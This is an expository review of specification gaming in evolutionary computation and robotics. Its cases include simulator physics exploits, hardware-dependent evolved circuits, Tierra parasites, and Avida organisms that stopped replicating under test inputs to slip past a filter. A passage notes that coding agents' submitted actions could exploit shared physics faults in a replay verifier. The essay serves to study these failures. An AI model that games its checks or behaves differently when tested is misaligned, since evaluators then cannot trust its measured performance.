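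The typical false overlap was 21.5 mm, and PhysX removed it within one step of 4 milliseconds. Moving an object that far in that time takes a speed of

0.0215 / 0.004 ≈ 5.4 m per second.

Lowering the threshold to the value already used in a later version of PhysX almost eliminated the fault. It then affected 1 episode of the benchmark's own scripted demonstration of the can task, down from 18.

The fault mostly lowered the robots' scores. Of 44 failures by one model on five container tasks, 40 included an object that moved in this unexplained way. A few of the model's successes also included such movement, since a can that flies out may land back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues tested models that were already trained, so selection could not have turned the fault into a strategy.

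When the researchers placed the can in the basket in 300 slightly different positions, with no robot present, it flew out from 91 per cent of them and typically landed about 1.5 m away. A search that rewarded throwing distance would probably exploit this fault quickly. Adding noise to a simulator can stop a search from benefiting from an exploit that needs exact conditions, but this one works from almost anywhere in the basket.

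Some of the systems that now control simulated robots can also write and run their own code, which gives them more ways to interfere with a test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, tested AI coding agents on robot tasks in several settings. In one, the agent has full access to the simulator and can restart it without limit to search for a solution by trial and error. The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 77 per cent of 391 tasks in this setting, against 30 per cent when it had only the robot's sensors and, in most tasks, no restarts. Restarts and exact information also help a legitimate attempt, and giving the agent both in the harder setting closed most of the gap, so the gap is not evidence of exploits.

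In the setting with full access, the agent usually submits a list of robot movements, and a separate program replays them in another copy of the simulator to check whether the task succeeded. The agent therefore gains nothing by altering its own copy, or by deleting files as the GenProg variant did. But if both copies have the same physics fault, movements that exploit it will also succeed in the replay.

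## Reports from physical devices and robot bodies

A circuit or robot tested on real hardware can't exploit errors in simulated physics, because the test uses no simulation. But the search can use any physical property that affects the score, including properties the experimenter has never considered. Embodiment (the part that body, materials and surroundings play in producing behaviour) has helped evolutionary searches produce very economical designs, but it has also made some of them dependent on one particular chip, room or body.

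### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, tested every candidate circuit on a real chip at the University of Sussex. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells. A computer can change the cells' functions and connections by rewriting bits in the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of a 64 by 64 grid. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass on either the result or an incoming signal. Each cell took 18 bits to set up, so the genotype for all 100 cells was 1,800 bits long.

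The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, because the circuit can time each wave, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, but the two waves repeat every 1,000,000 and 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

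The run started from 50 random strings. In each generation the computer kept the best circuit unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. To score a circuit, the equipment fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an instrument called an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If i is the integrator's reading at the end of a burst, the score was

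fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of i over the five 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of i over the five 10 kHz bursts) |

where k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973.

The formula gives a higher score for a larger difference between the average outputs for the two tones, in either direction. The constants correct for a small error in the integrator. A circuit that only connects its input to its output produces a voltage that is high half the time at both frequencies, so it should score zero. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, and the ratio of the constants implies that its reading for such a circuit was about 0.7 per cent higher at 1 kHz. When Thompson set both constants to 1, this difference gave these useless circuits a score above zero, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson was testing on a real chip instead of a simulator, but the score still depended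 on a measuring instrument, so selection could favour circuits that scored well only because of the instrument's errors.

Earlier attempts had recorded only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, and they failed. The integrator let selection reward much smaller improvements. In the first generation, the best circuit gave a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input. By generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very strange waveforms in between. A digital designer keeps each group of transistors fully on or fully off, but nothing in the score required this, and the evolved circuit used them as analogue components. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped the run at 5,000. At five seconds per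 circuit, the tests took

5 × 50 × 5,000 = 1,250,000 seconds,

or about 14.5 days, which fits Thompson's figure of two to three weeks for the whole experiment.

### Cells that mattered without a connecting path

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which left about half of the cells. A program then picked cells at random and clamped each one, fixing its output at a constant 0 or 1. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it kept the clamp and tried another cell. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect individually, although clamping them all made a noticeable difference. For these, Thompson watched an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change.

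Only 32 cells mattered, and some of them had no connected path to the output. Clamping those in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay. Clamping one at the bottom right badly degraded the circuit, although none of its neighbours used the result it computed. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through either the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but Lehman and colleagues present electromagnetic coupling as the established explanation.

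Bird and Layzell (2002) report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that later analysis found the circuit's timing relied on a subtle analogue property, which affected delays inside the circuit depending on the input frequency. They suggest this property was parasitic capacitance, the small charge that wires and transistors store unintentionally.

### Tests of temperature and position

Retellings often make the circuit sound more fragile than it was. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, writes that it failed on another chip or on another area of the same chip. Thompson's 1996 measurements show a more gradual decline.

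| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Chip at about 26 to 36 °C, the range during evolution | Perfect |
| Chip heated to 43.0 °C | Brief drops in the output for the 10 kHz tone |
| Chip cooled to 23.5 °C | Brief rises in the output for the 1 kHz tone |
| Different region of the same chip, previous best circuit | Score about 7 per cent lower |
| Different region, another circuit from the final population | Within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score |
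| Different region, after 100 more generations | Perfect |

Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The temperature shifted the frequencies at which the output changed. In normal conditions, the output was steady at 5 volts for input frequencies above about 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for those below about 1.6 kHz. Both tones were some distance from these limits, so the circuit began to make errors only when a limit shifted far enough to reach one of the tones.

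To test the effect of position, Thompson loaded the whole final population into the new region. The population recovered after 100 generations, or about seven hours at the original rate. When Thompson moved the recovered population back to the original region, the circuit that had been best in the new region did worse, but another worked perfectly. The closely related population therefore contained variants suited to different pieces of silicon.

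The 1996 paper did not include a test on a second chip, but the circuit later performed worse on another chip of the same model, so it did depend on particular hardware. This would matter to an engineer because a product needs one design that works on every chip, and most manufacturers could not spend seven hours adapting each copy. Temperature would also matter. Layzell puts the operating range of most commercial integrated circuits at around ±60 °C, compared with ±5 °C for the tone discriminator.

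### Attempts to evolve robust circuits

Thompson proposed testing each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different production batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit would score well only if it worked on all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so this would not slow the search.

Layzell thought testing on many chips was the only practical way to evolve reproducible circuits with a wide temperature range without restricting their design in advance. Changing the temperature of a single chip during every test would take too long, and rapid changes could damage its packaging. But Layzell also worried that testing on many chips would rule out useful physical properties before anyone had discovered them. The tone discriminator needed only 32 cells partly because it could use properties that vary from chip to chip, and a circuit that must work on every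 chip cannot depend on those properties.

Thompson pursued the idea in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), using an apparatus called the Evolvatron that exposed circuits to a range of controlled conditions as they evolved. In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), Thompson and Layzell returned to the task of distinguishing 1 kHz from 10 kHz, this time requiring robustness. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*, used that experiment to examine whether a search that ignores some rules of digital design can still produce an effective, robust circuit.

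Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, explain that the manufacturer, Xilinx, later discontinued Thompson's chip series. The chips that replaced it had secret or encrypted configuration formats, so researchers could no longer evolve the bits directly. Whitley and colleagues resumed the work on a modern chip whose format other people had reverse-engineered. They first loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four nominally identical chips, at the same room temperature and humidity. It ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of almost 6 per cent. The circuit had not evolved on any of the chips, so the spread roughly indicates how much the hardware itself varies.

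They then evolved an oscillator with a target frequency, scoring each circuit by how many times its voltage rose past a threshold in one second. The best circuit got the maximum score, but on an oscilloscope its output was a steady high voltage with irregular dips. When the researchers measured it again, the frequency was off by as much as 100 Hz. The score counted pulses without checking their spacing, and testing on real hardware does not fix this.

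### Circuits that used the laboratory

Layzell built the Evolvable Motherboard, a board of about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect transistors in almost any arrangement. One early task was to evolve a NOT gate, a circuit that gives a low output for a high input and a high output for a low input. After about 2,500 generations, a circuit did this almost perfectly, although it did not use the board's 0-volt line and so should not have worked. Its only path to 0 volts ran through the oscilloscope Layzell was using to observe it. When Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, the circuit stopped working.

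The oscilloscope had a resistance of 10 million ohms, and the circuit also worked in a simulation that included this resistance. It scored almost the same when Layzell replaced its transistors, so it didn't rely on their peculiarities. An engineer could probably have made it portable by adding one resistor, whereas nobody knew which components would make the tone discriminator portable.

Layzell later used the board to evolve oscillators from ten transistors without capacitors, with a target of 25 kHz. Oscillation is very unlikely to arise by chance in a random network of transistors, and preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation had failed. Layzell therefore gave circuits credit for any output signal, even noise. Bird and Layzell report the score as

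fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k a constant. A circuit with a frequency of 60 Hz or less scored only a, so the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply could not pass for oscillation.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored highly, but the oscilloscope showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly changing frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance that a receiver needs. When a person held a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

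The radio circuits scored well because of how the equipment measured them. It registered any signal above 10 millivolts and took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds, which is only 50 cycles at 25 kHz. The radio signals were apparently steady enough over that time. Layzell had excluded mains hum as a source of stray signals, but not radio. The receivers failed at the task and the successful oscillators were different circuits, although the evolved radio is sometimes described as an oscillator that turned out to be a receiver.

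Swapping the transistors in the successful circuits for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Some circuits stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite filters on the power supply. When the computer loaded them again, these circuits worked whether the iron was on or off, as long as the switches were set in their original order. Bird and Layzell suspect that this order left an electric charge somewhere in the circuit, which a small disturbance in the power supply could remove.

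Bird and Layzell argue that the radio circuits had acquired a new sense, and that a simulated device could not do so in practice. A programmer has to specify how each stimulus affects each component, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to keep the simulation manageable. Nobody studying oscillators would have included radio waves from the office computers. The only earlier example they know of is an electrochemical device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Metal threads grew between electrodes in a dish of solution, and Pask rewarded useful growth with more current. Within about half a day, the device could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

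Sims's twitching swimmers also exploited an effect that their programmer had not foreseen, but that effect existed only in the program, while a circuit that detects radio waves uses a real signal. This makes evolution on hardware more promising than evolution in simulation for developing new kinds of sensor. But when the goal is an oscillator, a real radio signal is as unwelcome as a numerical error, and possibly harder to remove.

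### Robots that spun towards a lamp

Richard Watson, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack evolved controllers on eight small wheeled robots driving around the same pen, with a lamp in the middle (*Embodied Evolution*, 2002). No central computer chose parents. Each robot kept a record of its success, which they called its energy, that rose when the robot reached the lamp and fell slightly whenever it broadcast part of its controller to robots nearby. Robots with more energy broadcast more often and were less likely to accept other robots' broadcasts. An electrified floor supplied power, so the robots could run for hours.

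Each controller received a single bit, indicating which of the robot's two light sensors detected more light, and used four weights to set the wheel speeds. The researchers also designed a controller by hand, based on Braitenberg's ideas, which steered left or right towards the brighter side. In many runs, the evolved robots instead always turned in the same direction and looped their way to the lamp by tightening or widening the curve according to the light. Others reversed briefly to correct their heading, and a few drove to the lamp backwards.

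The evolved robots eventually reached the lamp more often than those with the hand-designed controller. In a statistical test over six runs of each, the probability that the evolved controllers were better was 0.935, slightly below the usual 0.95 threshold. Watson and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference. The robots read their light sensors infrequently, so a robot with the hand-designed controller had to drive below top speed to avoid turning too far between readings, while the looping robots could go faster. Looping might also cope better with walls, other robots and small differences between bodies, or it might be easier for the search to find.

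Counting the possible controllers gives some support to the last suggestion. Each of the four weights was a whole number from −8 to 7, so there were 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations. If wheel speed simply follows the weighted inputs, 45,800 of these make the robot turn in the same direction whichever sensor receives more light. Only 6,580 make it turn left when the left sensor receives more light and right when the right one does. Many controllers in the larger group would never reach the lamp, because looping also requires the curve to change by the right amount. A random search would still produce candidates for looping about seven times as often as candidates for the hand-designed behaviour.

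In 2002, Watson and colleagues presented these explanations as hypotheses they planned to investigate. Lehman and colleagues, who include Watson, later presented several of them as established, but gave no measurements that separate their effects.

Watson and colleagues point out that sensor timing, collisions and differences between robots are hard to simulate. Evolution in a simulator that left these out might have favoured the more direct route. Running many robots at once also makes evolution on real robots faster. They cite an example that would take five years on one robot, and calculate that 100 robots could finish in about 18 days.

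A real test environment may still differ from the place where people will use the robots, which is unlikely to have an electrified floor. The method also creates a new possible loophole. A robot can pass on its controller only when it is close to another robot, so selection might favour staying near other robots over reaching the lamp. Watson and colleagues list this as a risk but do not report that it happened. They called their method embodied evolution, and *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) reviews later research on robots that evolve continuously as a group.

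### Bodies used in unforeseen ways

A robot's body can also lead to unintended solutions in simulation, because its shape allows movements that the designer has not considered. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a large collection of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could keep walking if a leg broke. They used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate for each combination of chosen traits. The traits were the proportion of time each of the six feet touched the ground, and the algorithm searched for the fastest gait for every combination.

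One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground the whole time, and the team assumed that no gait could satisfy it. Lehman and colleagues report that the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The simulator recorded contact by the feet, not by other parts of the legs, and excluded the first few tenths of a second, when the robot was turning over. Unlike Sims's falling creatures, the robot did walk. Since the aim was to collect as many different gaits as possible, this one was arguably useful, particularly for a robot with damaged feet.

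Another team used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so it could not open or close. They expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, the algorithm found a movement in which the arm swept quickly across the table and struck the box so that the box forced the fingers apart. The gripper then held the box firmly, and the arm could carry it to many more positions.

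The movement earned a good score but defeated the purpose of the experiment, which was to find out what the arm could do without a working gripper. The researchers had disabled the gripper's own movement and assumed that this would prevent gripping, but an outside force could still open the fingers. Lehman and colleagues don't say whether this happened on a real arm or only in a simulator. On a real arm, the movement might damage the gripper, and a score based only on where the box ends up would not reflect the damage.

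David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen came across a similar case in 1996. They were evolving neural networks to make a simulated arm called OSCAR-6 reach for points in the air. After they modified the simulator, the search took five times as long. They watched the arm and found that a bug had disabled its main motor, so the arm could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it reached a target by slowly moving its elbow away and then whipping it back, which turned the whole arm by inertia. It repeated this movement until it arrived.

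Friction probably explains why the slow and fast movements did not cancel out. A slow swing of the elbow pushes weakly on the base, so friction can hold the base still, while a fast swing pushes hard enough to turn it. If so, whether the trick works on a real arm depends on how accurately the simulator models friction in the joint. The software fault made the task harder rather than raising the score, and the networks still succeeded well enough that the slower search was the only sign of the fault.

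## Experiments with digital organisms and signalling robots

In Tierra and Avida, the experimenter sets the rules of a small world instead of a score to maximise, but the outcome can still be very different from what they intended.

Software also makes runs easy to repeat. A single report of a surprising result shows that it is possible, but researchers can estimate how often it happens by repeating the run dozens of times from different random starts. They can also find out why it happens by comparing runs that differ in only one condition.

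### How parasites arose in Tierra

In Tierra, an 80-instruction ancestor and its descendants shared a single block of memory. Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that a program could write only to its own part of the memory but could read and execute the code of any other program. Once programs filled about 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting them, starting mainly with those that were old or had made many errors.

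The programs also found code by matching patterns. In most machine languages, a jump instruction gives the number of a memory location. Ray wanted something closer to molecular biology, where molecules bind because their surfaces match, so a Tierran jump or call is followed by a short pattern made up of two do-nothing instructions, 0 and 1. The virtual computer searches the surrounding memory for the nearest complementary pattern, with every 0 and 1 swapped, and continues from there. The ancestor marked its copying routine with 1100, so a call followed by 0011 would run it. It marked its own end with 1110.

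To reproduce, the ancestor located its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, reserved that much memory and called its copying routine. A single-bit mutation could change the routine's label from 1100 to 1110, the label that marked the ancestor's end. The mutant then measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. But when the offspring searched for 1100, the search continued past its own boundary, usually up to a limit of 200 to 400 instructions. If a neighbour's copying routine was within that distance, the offspring's processor ran it and copied the offspring.

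This parasite could not replicate alone, but copying it took fewer instructions than copying the ancestor. The ancestor executed 813 instructions for each replication after the first, or about ten for every instruction it copied. At the same ratio, a 45-instruction parasite needs about 460 instructions, so it can replicate more often if every program gets an equal share of processor time. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions.

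Ray tested these relationships by growing selected programs together. The parasite and the ancestor coexisted in a stable cycle, but the parasite soon died out among certain 79-instruction programs. A 51-instruction parasite later got around this resistance. Ray tried 14 other parasites of the same length, and none could invade.

An 80-instruction "hyper-parasite" then evolved that exploited the parasites. It differed from the ancestor in 19 instructions, and its copying routine did not return control to the program that had called it. Ray explains that the parasite's processor continued into the hyper-parasite's code, which replaced the parasite's stored location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. Parasites died out, and 61-instruction programs evolved that could replicate only beside similar programs. Programs of 27 instructions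 then invaded these groups by capturing processors as they passed between neighbours.

Lehman and colleagues report that Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. The parasites still depended on Ray's rules, since they needed both the pattern search and permission to execute other programs' code. Equal shares of processor time favoured small programs, and when Ray favoured large ones instead, programs in one run grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

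### Ofria's test-sensitive organisms

Avida executes programs faster if they perform set tasks, such as logical operations on input numbers. Charles Ofria, of Michigan State University, wanted to know how populations cope with high mutation rates. A program might leave more descendants because it performed tasks and so copied itself faster, or because mutations harmed it less. To study the second effect alone, Ofria tried to block every mutation that made a program replicate faster.

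Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant by itself in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The rule deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so an organism that did not replicate during the test passed it and could still replicate quickly in the main population. Later mutations that made such a lineage even faster would also have passed, because the organisms would still have stopped replicating on the test inputs.

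Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the main population's inputs. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms now used the randomness of the inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time.

A simple model shows why this paid. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability p. It passes the test if it does not perform the task there, which has probability 1 − p, and it benefits later if it does perform the task, which has probability p. The probability of both is

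p(1 − p).

| Probability of performing the task | Passes the test | Passes and later benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, where its slope, 1 − 2p, is zero. If a surviving organism has n later chances to perform the task, the expected number of benefits is n × p(1 − p), which peaks at the same point. But faster replication compounds over generations, so a lineage that was rarely tested might do better with p above one half. Lehman and colleagues use one half as an example and do not report measured frequencies.

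The fix that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism could therefore no longer keep a higher speed afterwards by replicating slowly in one test.

Lehman and colleagues describe the organisms as "playing dead". Whether or not this counts as goal misgeneralization, the programs did not need to represent a test or an experimenter. Ofria's filter removed mutants that replicated quickly on the test inputs, so the fast mutants that remained were those that replicated quickly only on other inputs.

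### Programs that resist change

Ofria's interest in robustness had a theoretical basis. At high mutation rates, a program's own speed matters less than the average speed of the program and its mutants. For example, a program that makes ten copies in a given time, of which 20 per cent work, leaves two working offspring. One that makes six in the same time, of which half work, leaves three. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, confirmed that selection can favour the slower type. They used 40 pairs of populations, with a mutation rate four times higher in one of each pair.

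A similar effect causes "bloat" in genetic programming, the use of evolution to write programs. Researchers found that evolved programs kept growing and filled up with code that they could delete without changing the result. This useless code did nothing for the score but made offspring safer. If a program has c instructions that matter and j that do not, one change at a random position hits something important with probability

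c / (c + j).

If a program has 50 important instructions and no useless ones, a mutation is certain to hit an important one. Adding 450 useless instructions lowers that probability to 0.1. This protection depends on making a fixed number of changes to each program. If every instruction has its own fixed chance of mutation, extra code doesn't protect the rest. Lehman and colleagues point out that bloated programs take longer to run, and that they improve more slowly because most changes have no effect.

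Selection can also reduce the mutation rate itself. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) first ran Avida populations at 15 fixed mutation rates, with 50 runs at each, for about 15,000 generations. Final fitness was highest at about 4.64 mutations per genome per generation. They then let the rate evolve, starting from either 10 or 0.001. In both cases, the mutation rate and fitness ended orders of magnitude below their values in the best fixed-rate runs. Lehman and colleagues cite this experiment but overstate its result, writing that evolution "turns off mutations entirely" when it controls the rate.

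The mutation rate that works best in the long run is very harmful at first. If mutations occur independently, the share of offspring without any is e^−4.64, or about 1 per cent, and most mutations that have an effect are harmful. Clune and colleagues ran contests between organisms with the optimal rate and otherwise identical ones that never mutated and so could never improve. The non-mutating organisms won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations.

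The researchers suspected that the problem was caused by improvements that first require a change for the worse. They built a simpler world in which fitness depended only on how many copies of one instruction a genome contained. The evolved mutation rates came close to the optimum when a population could improve steadily or had to cross only a narrow range of worse genotypes, but fell far below it when the range was wider.

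A further experiment tested the cause by having organisms with the optimal mutation rate compete against organisms with a quarter of that rate. The optimal type took over in 149 of 250 runs when both types started on the near side of the gap, and in 242 when one organism of the optimal type started on the far side. Low mutation rates therefore gain their advantage largely before a rare improvement appears.

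### A step counter in one population of 50

Repeated runs can also show that a striking result is rare. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) ran 50 Avida populations in which organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients. An organism could sense only the cell it occupied, which might contain nutrients, an instruction to turn left or right, or nothing. It could detect the end of the trail only by stepping past it.

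Each new step on the trail doubled the organism's bonus, and each step off the trail cancelled one doubling. Overshooting by one cell therefore halved the bonus, and the researchers thought no organism could do better. One population evolved an organism that avoided this loss on trails with right turns. It counted its steps, turned around at a set distance and finished on the trail. On trails with left turns, it still overshot by one cell.

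Lehman and colleagues say the organism stopped exactly at the end of the trail, which makes the method sound more reliable than it was. The population had evolved on only four trails, two with right turns and two with left. When Grabowski and colleagues lengthened one of the right-turn trails, the organism turned back before the end. On a new, longer right-turn trail, it walked the whole way but failed to replicate. On a new left-turn trail, it took the first turn in the wrong direction and also failed to replicate. The counter was better than the researchers had thought possible, but it was fitted to the trails it had evolved on.

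### Robots that signalled near food

Selection can also produce unexpected signals between robots. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment with groups of ten simulated robots in a 3 m by 3 m arena. Food and poison stood near opposite corners, and both gave off red light. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper beneath them. Every 50 milliseconds, it gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that other robots could see. Using the light did not directly lower its score, but could attract competitors, and only eight robots could feed at once.

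The researchers evolved populations of 100 groups for 500 generations. Each group contained either ten identical robots or ten unrelated ones, and the researchers selected either the best 20 per cent of individual robots or the robots from the best 20 per cent of groups. For each of the four combinations, they compared 20 runs with working blue lights to 20 with the lights disabled.

| Robots in a group | Selection acts on | Group performance with working lights |
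|---|---|---|
| Identical | Groups | Higher |
| Identical | Individuals | Higher |
| Unrelated | Groups | Higher |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Lower |

In the 20 runs with identical robots and selection of groups, robots signalled near the food in 12 and near the poison in eight. Signalling near the food worked better, with an average score of 259.6 against 197.0. Yet none of these runs switched systems in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have made communication fail. A researcher who had done only one run could easily have mistaken the inferior system for the best that selection could produce.

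When the robots were unrelated and selected individually, they tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs they were nevertheless attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggested that robots in early generations had flashed at random, and because they gathered at the food, most of the blue light came from there. Robots that approached blue light therefore found food sooner. Later, robots could draw competitors away from the food by lighting up elsewhere.

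Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested the first part of this explanation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They again used 100 groups of ten unrelated robots, selected the best 20 per cent individually and regrouped their offspring at random. In one set of 20 runs, every robot had to emit blue light at random half the time. Blue light soon became more intense near the food than elsewhere, and the robots evolved an attraction to it. In a second set of 20 runs, the robots' use of the light could evolve.

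To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by the amount of blue light. They then calculated

I = 1 − H / ln 4, where H = −Σ p ln p

and each p is the share of time the food lay in the quarter with a given rank. I is 0 if the light gives no clue to the food's direction and 1 if it always gives the direction away. If the bluest quarter contained the food 52 per cent of the time, and each of the others 16 per cent, I would be about 0.12. This was the peak in the second set of runs, at generation 16. The robots then evolved to light up less, especially near food, and the information fell.

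Signalling near food did not disappear entirely, which surprised the researchers. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up near food, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time they were there. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so lighting up near food became less of a disadvantage and selection against it weakened. Mutation also maintained some of the signalling. When the researchers cut the mutation and crossover rates to a hundredth of their original values, robots at the food lit up 8 per cent of the time instead of 12 per cent. The information carried by the light did not fall measurably, however, because more robots now gathered at the food.

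Lehman and colleagues add that some competing robots lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where others could not see their light. They cite a personal communication and do not say how many robots did this, so this account is much weaker evidence than the measurements of light emission.

### Agents that did well alone but worse together

Floreano and colleagues selected robots that had to forage in groups. Takata, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead selected agents individually and then tested copies of them together. In *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents*, they report that group performance fell in later generations while individual performance stayed high. *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization* (Takata, Maruyama and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version, gives the method and measurements.

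Each simulated agent used a small neural network to follow a pheromone, a chemical trail like those that ants leave. Its score was the amount of pheromone it encountered. During evolution, each agent moved alone around a field with five patches of pheromone. Every ten generations, the researchers made 1,024 copies of the best agent and ran them together in a field where the copies laid the pheromone themselves. The researchers recorded the average amount the copies collected but never used it for selection.

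In a representative run, group performance peaked around generation 500, when most of the agents settled into stationary clusters. After generation 1,000, the clusters became slightly larger and kept moving. The agents then collected about as much pheromone as at generation 100, although an agent on its own still performed as well as before. Takata and colleagues suggest random drift as one explanation. If many networks score equally well alone, selection does not distinguish between them, even when some perform much worse in groups.

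The 2026 paper attributes the decline to a weaker link between the agents' sensors and their movements. The measurements in the 2024 version don't fit this explanation well. In the representative run, the link was weakest around generation 500, when the group did best. In the later generations of ten runs, a weaker link usually went with better group performance. The correlation between the strength of the link and group performance averaged −0.41 and ranged from −0.91 to 0.03.

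The 2024 version also claims that over-optimizing individuals "almost always" makes groups less effective. The ten runs support a weaker claim, because group scores varied widely once individual scores were high. Floreano and colleagues could measure the effect of signalling by disabling the lights. A comparable test here would change the link between sensors and movement in agents that score equally well alone, then compare their group performance.

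## What a collection of reports can show

Many of the cases in the last four sections come from one article. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for people who study evolution in computers, and received 90 submissions. Their March 2018 preprint presented 27 anecdotes, and the 2020 journal version 32, from the work of more than 50 researchers. They call it a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone responsible for a chosen submission became a co-author.

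They read the anecdotes first and then sorted them into four categories.

| Category | What happened | Headed entries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | Selection favoured something other than what the experimenter meant to select | 5 | Sims's falling creatures |
| Unintended debugging | The search exploited a fault in software or hardware | 6 | Cheney's vibrating robots |
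| Exceeded expectations | The search found a legitimate solution that the experimenter had not expected | 8 | A table design that somebody built and used for nearly 20 years |
| Convergence with biology | The result resembled something in nature | 8 | Ray's parasites |

Lehman and colleagues called the first category "selection gone wild" in their preprint. The figure of 32 is not a count of failures, because only the first two categories are about scores or software that went wrong, and they account for 11 of the 27 headed entries, some of which contain several stories.

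The boundaries between categories are also loose. Babak Hodjat evolved sets of rules for forwarding one of several input signals, and some solutions seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring and tested a solution on every possible input. It was right every time, because it used the order in which the software evaluated the rules. This counts as exceeding expectations, although it depended on a detail of the software, much like a simulator exploit. Bloat, which slows a search down, appears under convergence with biology.

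### How far the checking went

Lehman and colleagues describe the collection as fact-checked and say they validated the stories with the original scientists. They don't explain what this involved, for example whether anyone reran old code or looked at old logs. Often the person who confirmed a story had also submitted it. Two of the stories, Feldt's aircraft brakes and the tic-tac-toe tournament, date from 1997, 21 years before the preprint.

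First-hand accounts are much better than rumours, but where an earlier paper exists, the collection's version is sometimes more dramatic, as with the Avida step counter, the evolved mutation rates and Thompson's tone discriminator. Researchers who had done the two Avida experiments helped write the collection, though Thompson did not. In all three cases, the core of the story is correct but the details are exaggerated.

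Other stories have no earlier paper to compare them with. The article cites no publication for the carbon search and only a personal communication for the robots that hid their lights behind the food.

### Why the stories had stayed unpublished

Before the collection, researchers mostly told these stories in their own groups, at conferences and as light relief in talks. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons for this. Surprise is a subjective experience, which many scientists consider out of place in a paper. The surprising result was usually irrelevant to the research question or got in its way, so the researchers fixed the bug and carried on. Papers also conventionally report only the final, successful experiments, and reviewers often enforce this.

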